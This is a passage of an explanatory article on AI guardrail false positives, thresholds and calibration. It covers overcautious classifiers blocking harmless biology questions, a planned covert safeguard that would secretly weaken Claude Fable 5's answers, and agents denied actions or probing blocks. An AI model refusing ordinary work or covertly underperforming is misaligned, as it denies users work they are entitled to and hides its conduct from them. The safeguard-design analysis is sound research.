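Maintainers had received 5,087 reports by November, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly without a firm's review. They had responded to 3,635 and patched 629. Neither number gives the share they confirmed, because a response may be a rejection and maintainers may be too busy to patch a bug they have confirmed.

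VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counted 34 published reports on curl from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. Curl's maintainers had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities (24% of the 25 they had assessed), rejected 19 and not yet assessed nine. VulnCheck also describes an earlier case in which five findings in curl turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives.

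The 24% and 94.2% figures don't necessarily conflict. The scanning service leaves the checking to maintainers, and a report that isn't a vulnerability can still describe a real bug. Stenberg considers AI very good at finding bugs but weak at judging whether they matter for security. Curl is also a single, heavily audited project, so its results may be unusual.

VulnCheck argues that the large number of duplicates casts doubt on the 94.2%. Duplicates are still real bugs, so they don't make Anthropic's figure wrong, but they do make it less useful to a maintainer. In OpenAI's rule, a second report of a known bug has an S of zero because it saves no time, and it still takes time to check.

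Stenberg estimates that checking a report takes hours to days, and says that better reports take longer. If a check takes four hours, as in the last row of the first table, a report needs about a 41% chance of being right to be worth reading. Curl's 24% would be too low, although some of the rejected reports may have been worth reading for the ordinary bugs they described.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot using MDASH in which GitHub and Microsoft did much more filtering before they contacted maintainers. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, so at most about one finding in 20 reached a maintainer.

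### Checking factual claims against sources

A guardrail can treat an answer much like a list of findings by splitting it into separate claims, scoring each one, and removing those that score too low. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that a laptop's warranty lasts two years, covers the battery and requires a receipt. If the warranty document supports the first and third claims but doesn't mention the battery, the guardrail can drop the battery claim and send the rest.

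A groundedness check tests whether the sources support a claim. A claim can pass and still be false if the sources are out of date. The check also rejects true claims that the sources leave out, which may be right for a customer service assistant but can remove a lot of correct information from answers to general questions.

The scoring often uses an entailment model, a small language model trained to predict whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. It can compare the claim with the whole document or with each sentence separately. A strict sentence-by-sentence check rejects a claim if any sentence appears to contradict it, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the length of the document. Repeated checks on a streamed reply increase the risk in the same way.

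Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared entailment models with general language models prompted to score each claim. On a set of biographies, the entailment model that read the whole document did at least as well as the general models. The paper reports a more than 100-fold saving in computation, but its single-pass estimates imply a saving of about 30-fold compared with gpt-oss-20b, one of the general models.

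When the researchers used a general model, asking it for a numerical score worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging several scores helped. Using a larger model or having the model reason in writing didn't reliably help.

### Conformal factuality

A score still needs a threshold. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, a method for choosing a threshold that gives a statistical guarantee. For example, an operator might want at least 80% of answers to contain no false claims after filtering.

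1. Collect some typical questions and have the model answer them. This is the calibration set.
2. Split each answer into claims, score the claims, and have people mark each one true or false.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim.
4. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of answers and α is the share of answers allowed to contain a false claim.

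Suppose nine calibration answers have lowest safe thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For an 80% target, the guardrail uses the eighth threshold, since 10 × 0.8 = 8, and removes claims that score below 0.70.

A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the answer comes from the same mix as the other nine, its threshold is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps before, between and after theirs. Eight of those gaps lie below 0.70, so there is an 80% chance that a threshold of 0.70 removes every false claim. This works even if the scores are inaccurate, but the guardrail will then remove more text.

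A 95% target needs at least 19 answers. Nine aren't enough because the calculation would require a tenth threshold, and nine answers give only nine. With fewer than 19, the only safe choice is to remove everything.

The guarantee applies to whole answers, so it is much stricter than the same percentage for the precision of individual claims. If an answer has ten claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 82%.

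Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, judging for themselves whether each claim was true. To score a claim, they generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained it. Removing roughly half the claims from biographies raised the share with no false claims from about 25% to 80%. The filtered answer about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, described his career but omitted his date and place of birth. Removing about a quarter of the claims from answers to general questions, or a tenth of the steps from solutions to mathematics problems, raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

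The 80% is an average over many possible calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data at random, using half to set the threshold and half to test it, and the results had a standard deviation of about nine points. An operator who calibrates once on a small set could therefore fall well below the target.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question come from the same mix, so any of them could equally well have been the new one. A new model version or a change in what users ask about can break this assumption.

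### What later tests found

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) pointed out that even when the guarantee holds on average, it may be less reliable for some topics than others, and that the filter can remove many accurate claims. They let the threshold vary with the kind of question and developed a way to improve the scores.

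In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) later compared both methods with their own. The original method sets its threshold by the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration answer, so a single badly scored claim can make the guardrail remove a lot of text. Noh and colleagues instead rank the claims by their estimated probability of being true, then keep adding claims until the next one would bring the product of the probabilities below a threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80 and a threshold of 0.90, the guardrail keeps the first three, whose product is 0.92. Their method also combines scores from three language models and sets a separate threshold for each group of questions.

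The table shows the share of claims each method kept in answers to medical questions.

| Target share of answers with no false claims | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

All three methods met the targets overall, but the original one did so by deleting almost everything. At the 80% target, it left 84% of the answers least likely to contain false claims fully correct, but only 73% of the riskiest. On biographies, it kept only 2% of claims at that target, far less than the half that Mohri and Hashimoto reported. The two studies used different answers and scores, so the amount of text lost in one test doesn't reliably predict the amount lost in another.

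Deleting every claim in an answer also inflates the results, because an empty answer contains no false claims. If a filter empties 60% of answers and half of the others are fully correct, 80% of answers count as free of false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how many answers still had any content, and whether they contained enough to answer the question. They found that strict targets often left answers with little or no content, even though the model and the scorer both had the right source documents.

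The guarantee also failed when the new answers differed from the calibration set. When Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

Noh and colleagues studied a milder mismatch by calibrating on easier questions than they tested on. With an 80% target, only 65% to 77% of answers were fully correct, depending on the group. They then resampled the calibration set to look more like the new questions, which raised the range to between 75% and 84%. Resampling doesn't need new labels, but the operator has to notice that the questions have changed.

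## What happens after a flag

The harm from a false positive depends heavily on how the system responds to the flag, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure. The hypothetical guardrail from earlier wrongly flags 210 of 9,900 acceptable outputs, a rate of 2.1%. If each wrong flag ends the user's task and loses them ten minutes, the total is 35 hours. If the system instead retries automatically and adds ten seconds, the total is 35 minutes.

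A gentler response can also prevent less harm when the flag is correct. For example, if a tool puts a warning above instructions for a weapon, the reader still gets the instructions.

| Response | What the user sees | What a wrong flag costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A notice where the answer should be | The answer, plus time spent rewording or looking elsewhere |
| Remove a passage | The rest of the answer | A detail, which the user may not know is missing |
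| Have the model try again | Usually just a delay | A few seconds and some computing |
| Hand over to a weaker model | An answer from a different model | The difference in quality between the two models |
| Deny an action but let the agent continue | Often nothing | A detour, and sometimes a worse solution |
| Ask a person | A prompt to approve or reject | An interruption, or hours of waiting if nobody is there |
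| Stop the session | Unfinished work | Whatever the agent would still have done |

### Refusals, cuts and retries

A refusal is the easiest response to build, but it gives the user nothing. According to Anthropic, re-sending a refused request to the same Claude model usually produces another refusal.

The user may also have to pay for a mistaken flag. To discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any text appears. It charges for refusals about biology, competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for refusals about cybersecurity at that stage. If a classifier cuts off a reply partway, the user pays for the text already sent, whatever the category.

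Removing a passage does less harm if the user can see that something is missing. After the filter cut Michael Valpy's date and place of birth from his biography, the answer could still look complete. With a visible mark, the reader would at least know to look elsewhere.

A retry works best when the fault is in the output, such as a missing bracket in JSON, and the system gives the model a description of the error. If the detector flags the request itself, the user has to change it. For instance, a developer whose prompt asks Claude to write out its private reasoning can ask for a short explanation instead.

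### Handing over to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it sent requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that users would be told each time this happened, and that more than 95% of sessions never fell back to Opus. It argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal from Fable.

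This arrangement makes a broad classifier easier to tolerate. A wrong flag does the user almost no harm if Opus can answer the question as well as Fable, but on harder tasks the user loses whatever Fable would have added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable scores about the same as Opus 4.8 in areas where the classifiers trigger.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the trade-off by pointing out that the practical alternative was using Opus all the time. That is a good argument for most users, who could still use Fable for nearly everything, but a weak one for a biologist whose work triggered the classifier all day.

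The effect of a false positive also depends on how someone reaches the model. Anthropic's apps switched to Opus automatically. The API returned a refusal by default, and developers who wanted a fallback had to opt in to one or write their own. The same false positive could therefore give an app user a slightly weaker answer and an API user no answer.

One wrong flag can also affect later messages. When fallback is switched on in the API, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model answered a conversation and can send later requests straight to that model. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably refuse. But if the first flag was a mistake, the user may get the weaker model for the rest of the conversation.

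### Deny and continue

A coding agent can often reach its goal another way, so a guardrail can deny one action without ending the task. In Claude Code's auto mode, a denied tool call returns the reason for the denial and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. If auto mode stops the billing assistant from restarting the live job, the assistant might test the repaired script on sample data and leave the restart to the user.

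Anthropic says deny-and-continue makes its 0.4% false-positive rate tolerable. A task with 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, so if every block ended the session, more than half of such tasks would fail. With deny-and-continue, a false positive usually leads to only one retry.

Auto mode stops after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the process ends.

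If false positives were independent, they would almost never trigger these limits. At a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three in a row during 200 calls is about one in 80,000, and reaching 20 would take 5,000 harmless calls on average. But false positives probably cluster, because a blocked agent often tries something similar and the classifier still lacks the same information. In the independent test by Ji and colleagues, for example, the agent retried blocked restart commands one at a time.

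Suppose that after one wrong block, each further attempt has a 50% chance of being blocked too. A quarter of wrong blocks would then turn into three in a row, and about 18% of 200-call tasks would hit the limit. A user at the keyboard could continue by answering some prompts, but an overnight run would stop, and the user wouldn't find out until morning.

The limits are necessary because deny-and-continue also gives a dangerous agent more chances. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions in its March test. If an agent made three different dangerous attempts and the misses were independent, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the misses are likely to be correlated and many agents try something safer after a denial.

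OpenAI's Codex works similarly. After a denial, OpenAI tells the agent to continue only with a "materially safer alternative" and otherwise to stop and ask. Codex ends the current turn (its work on one user message) after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A long turn with only occasional denials won't reach the second limit, whereas Auto mode's limit of 20 gets easier to reach as a session grows.

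Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, including both correct and mistaken ones. They also report that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than it would under manual approval. People readily approve routine prompts, so asking them about only a few doubtful cases may get those cases more attention.

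Sometimes a warning is enough. When Claude Code's agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier can block the handoff. If it flags the results the second agent returns, it only adds a security warning, so a false positive doesn't discard finished work.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

At launch, Fable 5 also restricted requests for help developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would make Fable less effective on these requests, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activations, without telling the user or falling back to Opus. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

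Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical barrier would also work against the developers most willing to break them.

The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to a tool he uses for work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, and so increase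 the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that medical researchers would find the model "a bit dumb" whenever their work involved AI.

By the day after launch, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason. The company revised the system card on June 11.

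Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, concerned false positives. Anthropic said that people can test a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so making it robust takes time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". The company now called that choice "the wrong tradeoff". Mowshowitz accepts the reasoning but finds the decision indefensible. He agrees that a visible safeguard has to cover a much wider range of requests, because each notice helps attackers find the boundary.

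Anthropic's original reasoning counted false positives but gave too little weight to the harm each one does. A researcher who sees a notice can reword the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days building on it. The secrecy also affects people whose requests were never flagged, because they can't tell an ordinary bad answer from a sabotaged one. Mowshowitz estimates that visibly downgrading ten times as many cases, 0.3%, would do far less damage than making the people behind 3% of queries worry about hidden downgrades. His numbers are only illustrative, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Users also couldn't check the claim that false positives were rare, because they couldn't tell when the safeguard had acted.

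The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Howard's complaint applies equally to a visible restriction, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category. Mowshowitz, however, thinks a company may reasonably refuse to help competitors build rival models.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. Yet by September 2026, it charged for refusals in several categories, including frontier AI development, because false positives were few. This is weak evidence that visibility didn't require flagging a very broad range of requests, but it doesn't show that the classifier's precision is high.

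### What a useful notice contains

A notice should let the recipient work out what happened and what to do next. A person needs a short reason, the outcome of the request and a way to continue or object, while a program needs a fixed code.

A refusal from Anthropic's API normally contains a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and an explanation in ordinary language. Developers should display the explanation but base their software's logic on the category, because the explanation's wording can change. For example, the software can send a biology request to another model, or tell a developer to reword a prompt that asks for private reasoning. If the planned fallback model is too busy, the refusal can also include the name of a model to try directly.

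The code also matters for monitoring, because a refusal arrives as a technically successful response and a dashboard that counts only errors won't show it. The stop reason alone isn't always enough to identify a classifier block. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason, and the category identifies the classifier responsible. Some refusals have no category, so a developer should allow for that.

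How much detail a notice should give depends on the risk. A secrets rule can point to the exact string it flagged, since the developer needs to see it and an attacker learns little. Pointing to the sentence that triggered a weapons classifier would help honest users, but also people trying to get past it. Naming only the broad category is a reasonable compromise. The notice should also allow that the flag may be a mistake. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges in its documentation that harmless security work can trigger the "cyber" category.

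A notice about fallback should stay visible for as long as the fallback lasts. When the API sends a later message straight to the weaker model, the reply lacks the usual handover marker because no model refused that message. An application that looks only for the marker would notify the user once and then show no notice for the rest of the hour. Applications should instead check which model wrote each reply.

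Appeals are too slow for most single flags. Someone debugging a program needs another option within seconds, such as rewording the request, switching models or approving the action. Appeals are more useful when a flag leads to a lasting penalty. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* offers a form for banned users, a review button for members of a paused organization and an email address for people who think a warning was wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals between January and June 2026. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but they concerned account bans for many kinds of violation, so this rate is weak evidence about individual flags.

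People whose legitimate work keeps triggering a guardrail need a standing exception. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reduces blocking for approved security professionals, whose malware analysis might otherwise be interrupted repeatedly. Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days, so applying could be worthwhile for a malware analyst but won't help a programmer who triggers the classifier once while fixing a login page.

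### When the guardrail itself is unavailable

If a detector crashes, times out or returns something the system can't read, the guardrail must either pass the output unchecked (failing open) or hold it back (failing closed).

Suppose 100 outputs arrive during an outage and one of them is unacceptable. Failing open lets that one through, while failing closed blocks all 100, so the guardrail's precision during the outage falls to the base rate, 1%. Even a detector that works 99.9% of the time will, if it fails closed, block about 0.1% of acceptable outputs through outages alone, twice the 0.05% that Anthropic's probe-based system refused in total.

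Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on how much harm one missed output could do. A check for badly formatted text can usually fail open. A check on weapons instructions or on deleting a live database should fail closed, because nobody can undo the damage and an attacker could otherwise benefit from overloading the detector. The same choice applies when a detector refuses to judge, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did in *SafePyramid*. A guardrail that failed closed would have stopped all of those cases.

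A third option, often available, is to switch to another check. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code starts in manual mode if auto mode isn't available to a session, so a person decides. The user loses time but can keep working.

When the fallback model in Anthropic's API is overloaded, the original refusal stands. Anthropic therefore advises developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect. Without that capacity, a false positive at the busiest times will leave the user with no answer instead of the slightly weaker one they would normally get.

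Tools should also report guardrail outages separately from denials. Before a fix in April 2026, a timeout in Codex's automatic reviewer looked the same to users as a denial, according to the blog post *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026). Users might have abandoned a good command that they only needed to run again. Codex now reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

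## Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more unacceptable outputs but also flags more acceptable ones. The best setting depends on how common unacceptable outputs are and how much harm each kind of error does, and the operator has to estimate both.

### Precision depends on the base rate

Take a guardrail with recall r and false-positive rate f, and let b be the base rate, the share of all outputs that it should stop. The guardrail correctly flags a share r × b of all outputs and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − b). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

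precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests on its employees' actions, Claude Code's auto mode had a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The table applies those rates to a million actions at three hypothetical base rates.

| Dangerous actions | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
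| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

The number of wrong blocks hardly changes from row to row, but the number of dangerous actions to catch falls a hundredfold. Better recall would barely raise precision. When one action in 10,000 is dangerous, precision would be only 2.4% even if the classifier caught every dangerous action. Auto mode's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, roughly a fiftieth of the measured rate, for half of its blocks to be right.

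In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that searches a computer system's activity records for break-ins. In his example, a system records a million events a day, and 20 of them belong to break-ins. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right.

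A small error in estimating the false-positive rate can also create a lot of extra work for analysts. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which presents a method for setting thresholds, describes an email filter that sends 500 legitimate emails a day to an analyst at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analyst gets 750. The difference would be hard to see in a test with equal numbers of safe and malicious emails.

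### Weighing the two kinds of error

Low precision doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong, because one correct block may be worth many mistaken ones. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a false negative, and p the probability that a particular output is unacceptable. Passing the output has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

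p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The examples below use invented costs, in minutes of lost work.

| Situation | Wrong flag | Missed problem | Flag when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finds another route after a block; a miss takes a day to repair | 2 | 480 | 0.4% |
| Same agent, but a block ends an overnight run | 360 | 480 | 43% |
| Agent finds another route; a miss destroys a live database | 2 | 60,000 | 0.003% |
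| Chatbot withholds an answer; a miss is a harmless off-topic reply | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The first two rows differ only in what happens after a flag, but one threshold is about 100 times the other. An operator who makes the response to a flag gentler can therefore justify flagging much more.

With the figures in the first row, auto mode would be worth having even at a precision of 2%. It would make about 48 wrong blocks for each correct one, losing 96 minutes to save 480. This shows only that the guardrail is better than none. To decide whether to raise the threshold, the operator should look at the least suspicious outputs the guardrail flags. If only one in 1,000 of those is dangerous, flagging them wastes about 2,000 minutes for every 480 saved, and the threshold should go up.

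### Checking that scores mean what they seem to

The rule uses the probability that an output is unacceptable, but a detector's score may not match that probability. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often outputs are unacceptable. For example, about 30% of the outputs it scores at 30% should be unacceptable. To check this, an operator labels a sample of outputs, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share that were unacceptable. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 outputs.

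| Outputs in group | Average score | Unacceptable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 8 (1%) | 1 point |
| 160 | 50% | 48 (30%) | 20 points |
| 40 | 95% | 30 (75%) | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.80 × 1 + 0.16 × 20 + 0.04 × 20 = 4.8 points. Researchers often calculate it by comparing the detector's confidence in its verdicts with how often those verdicts are right.

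The average gap can be low even when the scores an operator relies on are badly wrong. The first group has the smallest gap, but its scores are twice as high as they should be, and an operator with a threshold of 0.4% relies on those low scores. Checking them takes many labels, because if 0.4% of outputs are unacceptable, a sample of 1,000 contains only about four.

Safety detectors have often done badly on this measure. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that even the best-calibrated detectors had average calibration errors of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and that several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a calibration error of 8.75% for its own detector, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate detectors in that comparison, but its confidence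 was less reliable, and it gave more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence.

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct miscalibrated scores. It converts each score to log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero, divides by a constant chosen from labeled examples, and converts the result back to a probability. With a constant of 2, a score of 98% becomes 87.5%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that this cut the calibration error of a detector that outputs only labels from 4.3% to 1.5%. Temperature scaling can't fix a detector whose scores are nearly all at zero or one. The reasoning detector in that comparison put 99.8% of its scores at those two values, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%. Na's reasoning detector had the same problem.

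A change in the base rate also breaks calibration. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a test set where half the outputs are unacceptable, and the operator then runs it on traffic where one in 1,000 is. If acceptable and unacceptable outputs each look the same as before, a score of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) now corresponds to odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. An operator whose threshold is a true probability of 0.4% should still flag that output, but should pass anything that scores below about 80%.

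### Setting a limit on false positives

Many operators can't quantify the harm from a missed problem but know how many wrong flags their users will tolerate. They can set the threshold to meet a maximum false-positive rate and accept the resulting recall. This works with uncalibrated scores, as long as the detector tends to score unacceptable outputs higher than acceptable ones. It also requires labels only for acceptable outputs, which are plentiful when problems are rare.

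If the threshold is set so that 5% of a sample of acceptable outputs score above it, the true false-positive rate will exceed 5% about half the time, because a sample's highest scores vary by chance. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method on 1,000 data sets, and the true rate was below 5% in only about half of them. Splitting each sample into five parts and averaging the results didn't help.

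Neyman–Pearson classification maximizes recall while keeping the false-positive rate under a set limit. Tong and colleagues show how to choose a threshold that keeps the rate under that limit with a stated confidence.

1. Set aside n acceptable outputs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the limit α, such as 1%, and the accepted risk δ of exceeding it, such as 5%.
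4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where k is the smallest number for which

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j items from n. The ideal threshold is the one that exactly 1% of all acceptable outputs would exceed. The k-th score falls below it only if at least k of the n sampled scores do. Each sampled score has a 99% chance of falling below the ideal threshold, so the sum is the binomial probability that at least k do.

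With 1,000 acceptable outputs, a 1% limit and a 5% risk, k is 996, so the guardrail may flag only four outputs in the sample. The obvious method would allow ten. The extra caution lowers recall, but by less when the sample is larger. With 10,000 outputs, the rule would allow about 83 flags, or 0.83%.

The strictest available threshold is the highest score in the sample of n acceptable outputs. Its false-positive rate exceeds the limit α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this probability equal to the accepted risk δ and solving for n gives the smallest usable sample. At a 5% risk, a limit of 1% requires 299 acceptable outputs, a limit of 0.4% requires 748, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

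Conformal calibration, used earlier to filter factual claims, gives a weaker guarantee. Its simplest rule would use the 991st of the 1,000 scores, which keeps the false-positive rate to 1% on average across samples, though the rate can exceed 1% with an unlucky sample. This is still better than common practice. At a 1% target, *ConformalGuard* found that the other methods it tested missed the target by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The worst, with Claude as the classifier, overshot by 3 points, producing four times as many false positives as intended. Conformal calibration stayed within the target on data like the calibration set.

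Such limits hold for any score, as *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) explains in a study of routing requests to simpler models. Recalibrating the scores cut the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of requests routed by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the detector ranked the requests mattered much more.

Limiting a guardrail's false-positive rate doesn't limit how many unacceptable outputs it misses, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes about its own calibration method. It doesn't ensure high precision either. If one output in 1,000 is unacceptable, a guardrail with a 1% false-positive rate can't exceed a precision of about 9%.

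Where a miss could be catastrophic, an operator can fix a minimum recall instead. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) does this with a "pessimistic threshold", set at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This catches every harmful example collected so far, but a single unusually low score can lower the threshold enough to cause many more false positives. It may also miss new attacks, since attackers will look for requests unlike the known ones.

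The paper's other threshold maximizes recall minus the false-positive rate, a common default known as the Youden index. The index gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of false-positive rate. But if one output in 1,000 is unacceptable, a point of false-positive rate covers 999 times as many outputs, so the index counts a miss as 999 times as bad as a wrong flag. That ratio may be right for a weapons filter but far too high for a check on tone.

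### Moving a threshold and improving a detector

*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which acceptable items have an average score of 0, unacceptable items have an average of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.65 keeps the false-positive rate at about 5% however common unacceptable items are. The threshold that minimizes total errors depends on how common they are. If unacceptable items are twice as common as acceptable ones, it is 0.65, which wrongly flags 25.7% of acceptable items. With guardrails, unacceptable outputs are rarer than acceptable ones. If one output in 1,000 is unacceptable, the threshold that minimizes total errors is about 4.5, and the detector catches fewer than 1% of unacceptable outputs.

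Now suppose that better training raises the average score of unacceptable outputs from 2 to 3.

| Detector | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 84% | 15.9% |
| Original | 1.65 | 64% | 4.9% |
| Improved | 1.65 | 91% | 4.9% |
| Improved | 2.00 | 84% | 2.3% |

Raising the original detector's threshold cuts false positives by about two-thirds but lowers recall by 20 points. The improved detector can cut them by more without lowering recall. If a company reports only a fall in false positives, readers can't tell whether it improved the detector or just raised the threshold.

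Changing the rules to permit a whole category of work also reduces flags, even if the detector is no better than before. After Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the drop to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities.

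### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would cause many false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though it soon got a normal answer.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5. Its safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine. One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. None of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security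 were blocked.

If the classifier really scored school biology higher than virology, no threshold could allow the first and block the second, so the classifier itself would have to change. The difference is only four questions, so it could be chance, and a virology exam question is harmless anyway. But the results suggest that the classifier was reacting to the subject of biology more than to danger.

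For the August 2026 retraining, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and built new training data from the result. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

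The announcement gives no recall for either version, so the 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more of the requests it should catch. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends. Suppose that 10 of every 100 earlier fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic still wants to stop. After the update, 15 fallbacks remain. If they include all 10, precision has risen from 10% to 67% and the classifier still catches all of those requests. If they include only five, precision has still risen, to 33%, but half of those requests now get through.

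The announcement also doesn't give the share of harmless biology requests that the classifier still flags. Anthropic later described the 85% as a drop in how often benign requests about elementary biology and medicine trigger the safeguards, which is different from a drop in all biology fallbacks. The two figures would match if nearly all the fallbacks had been on such requests, which is plausible given the outside test.

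### The case for a safety margin

Some of the remaining false positives come from the safety margin, which is the set of probably benign requests that Anthropic chooses to flag. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Its cybersecurity rules show what falls inside. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as building ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
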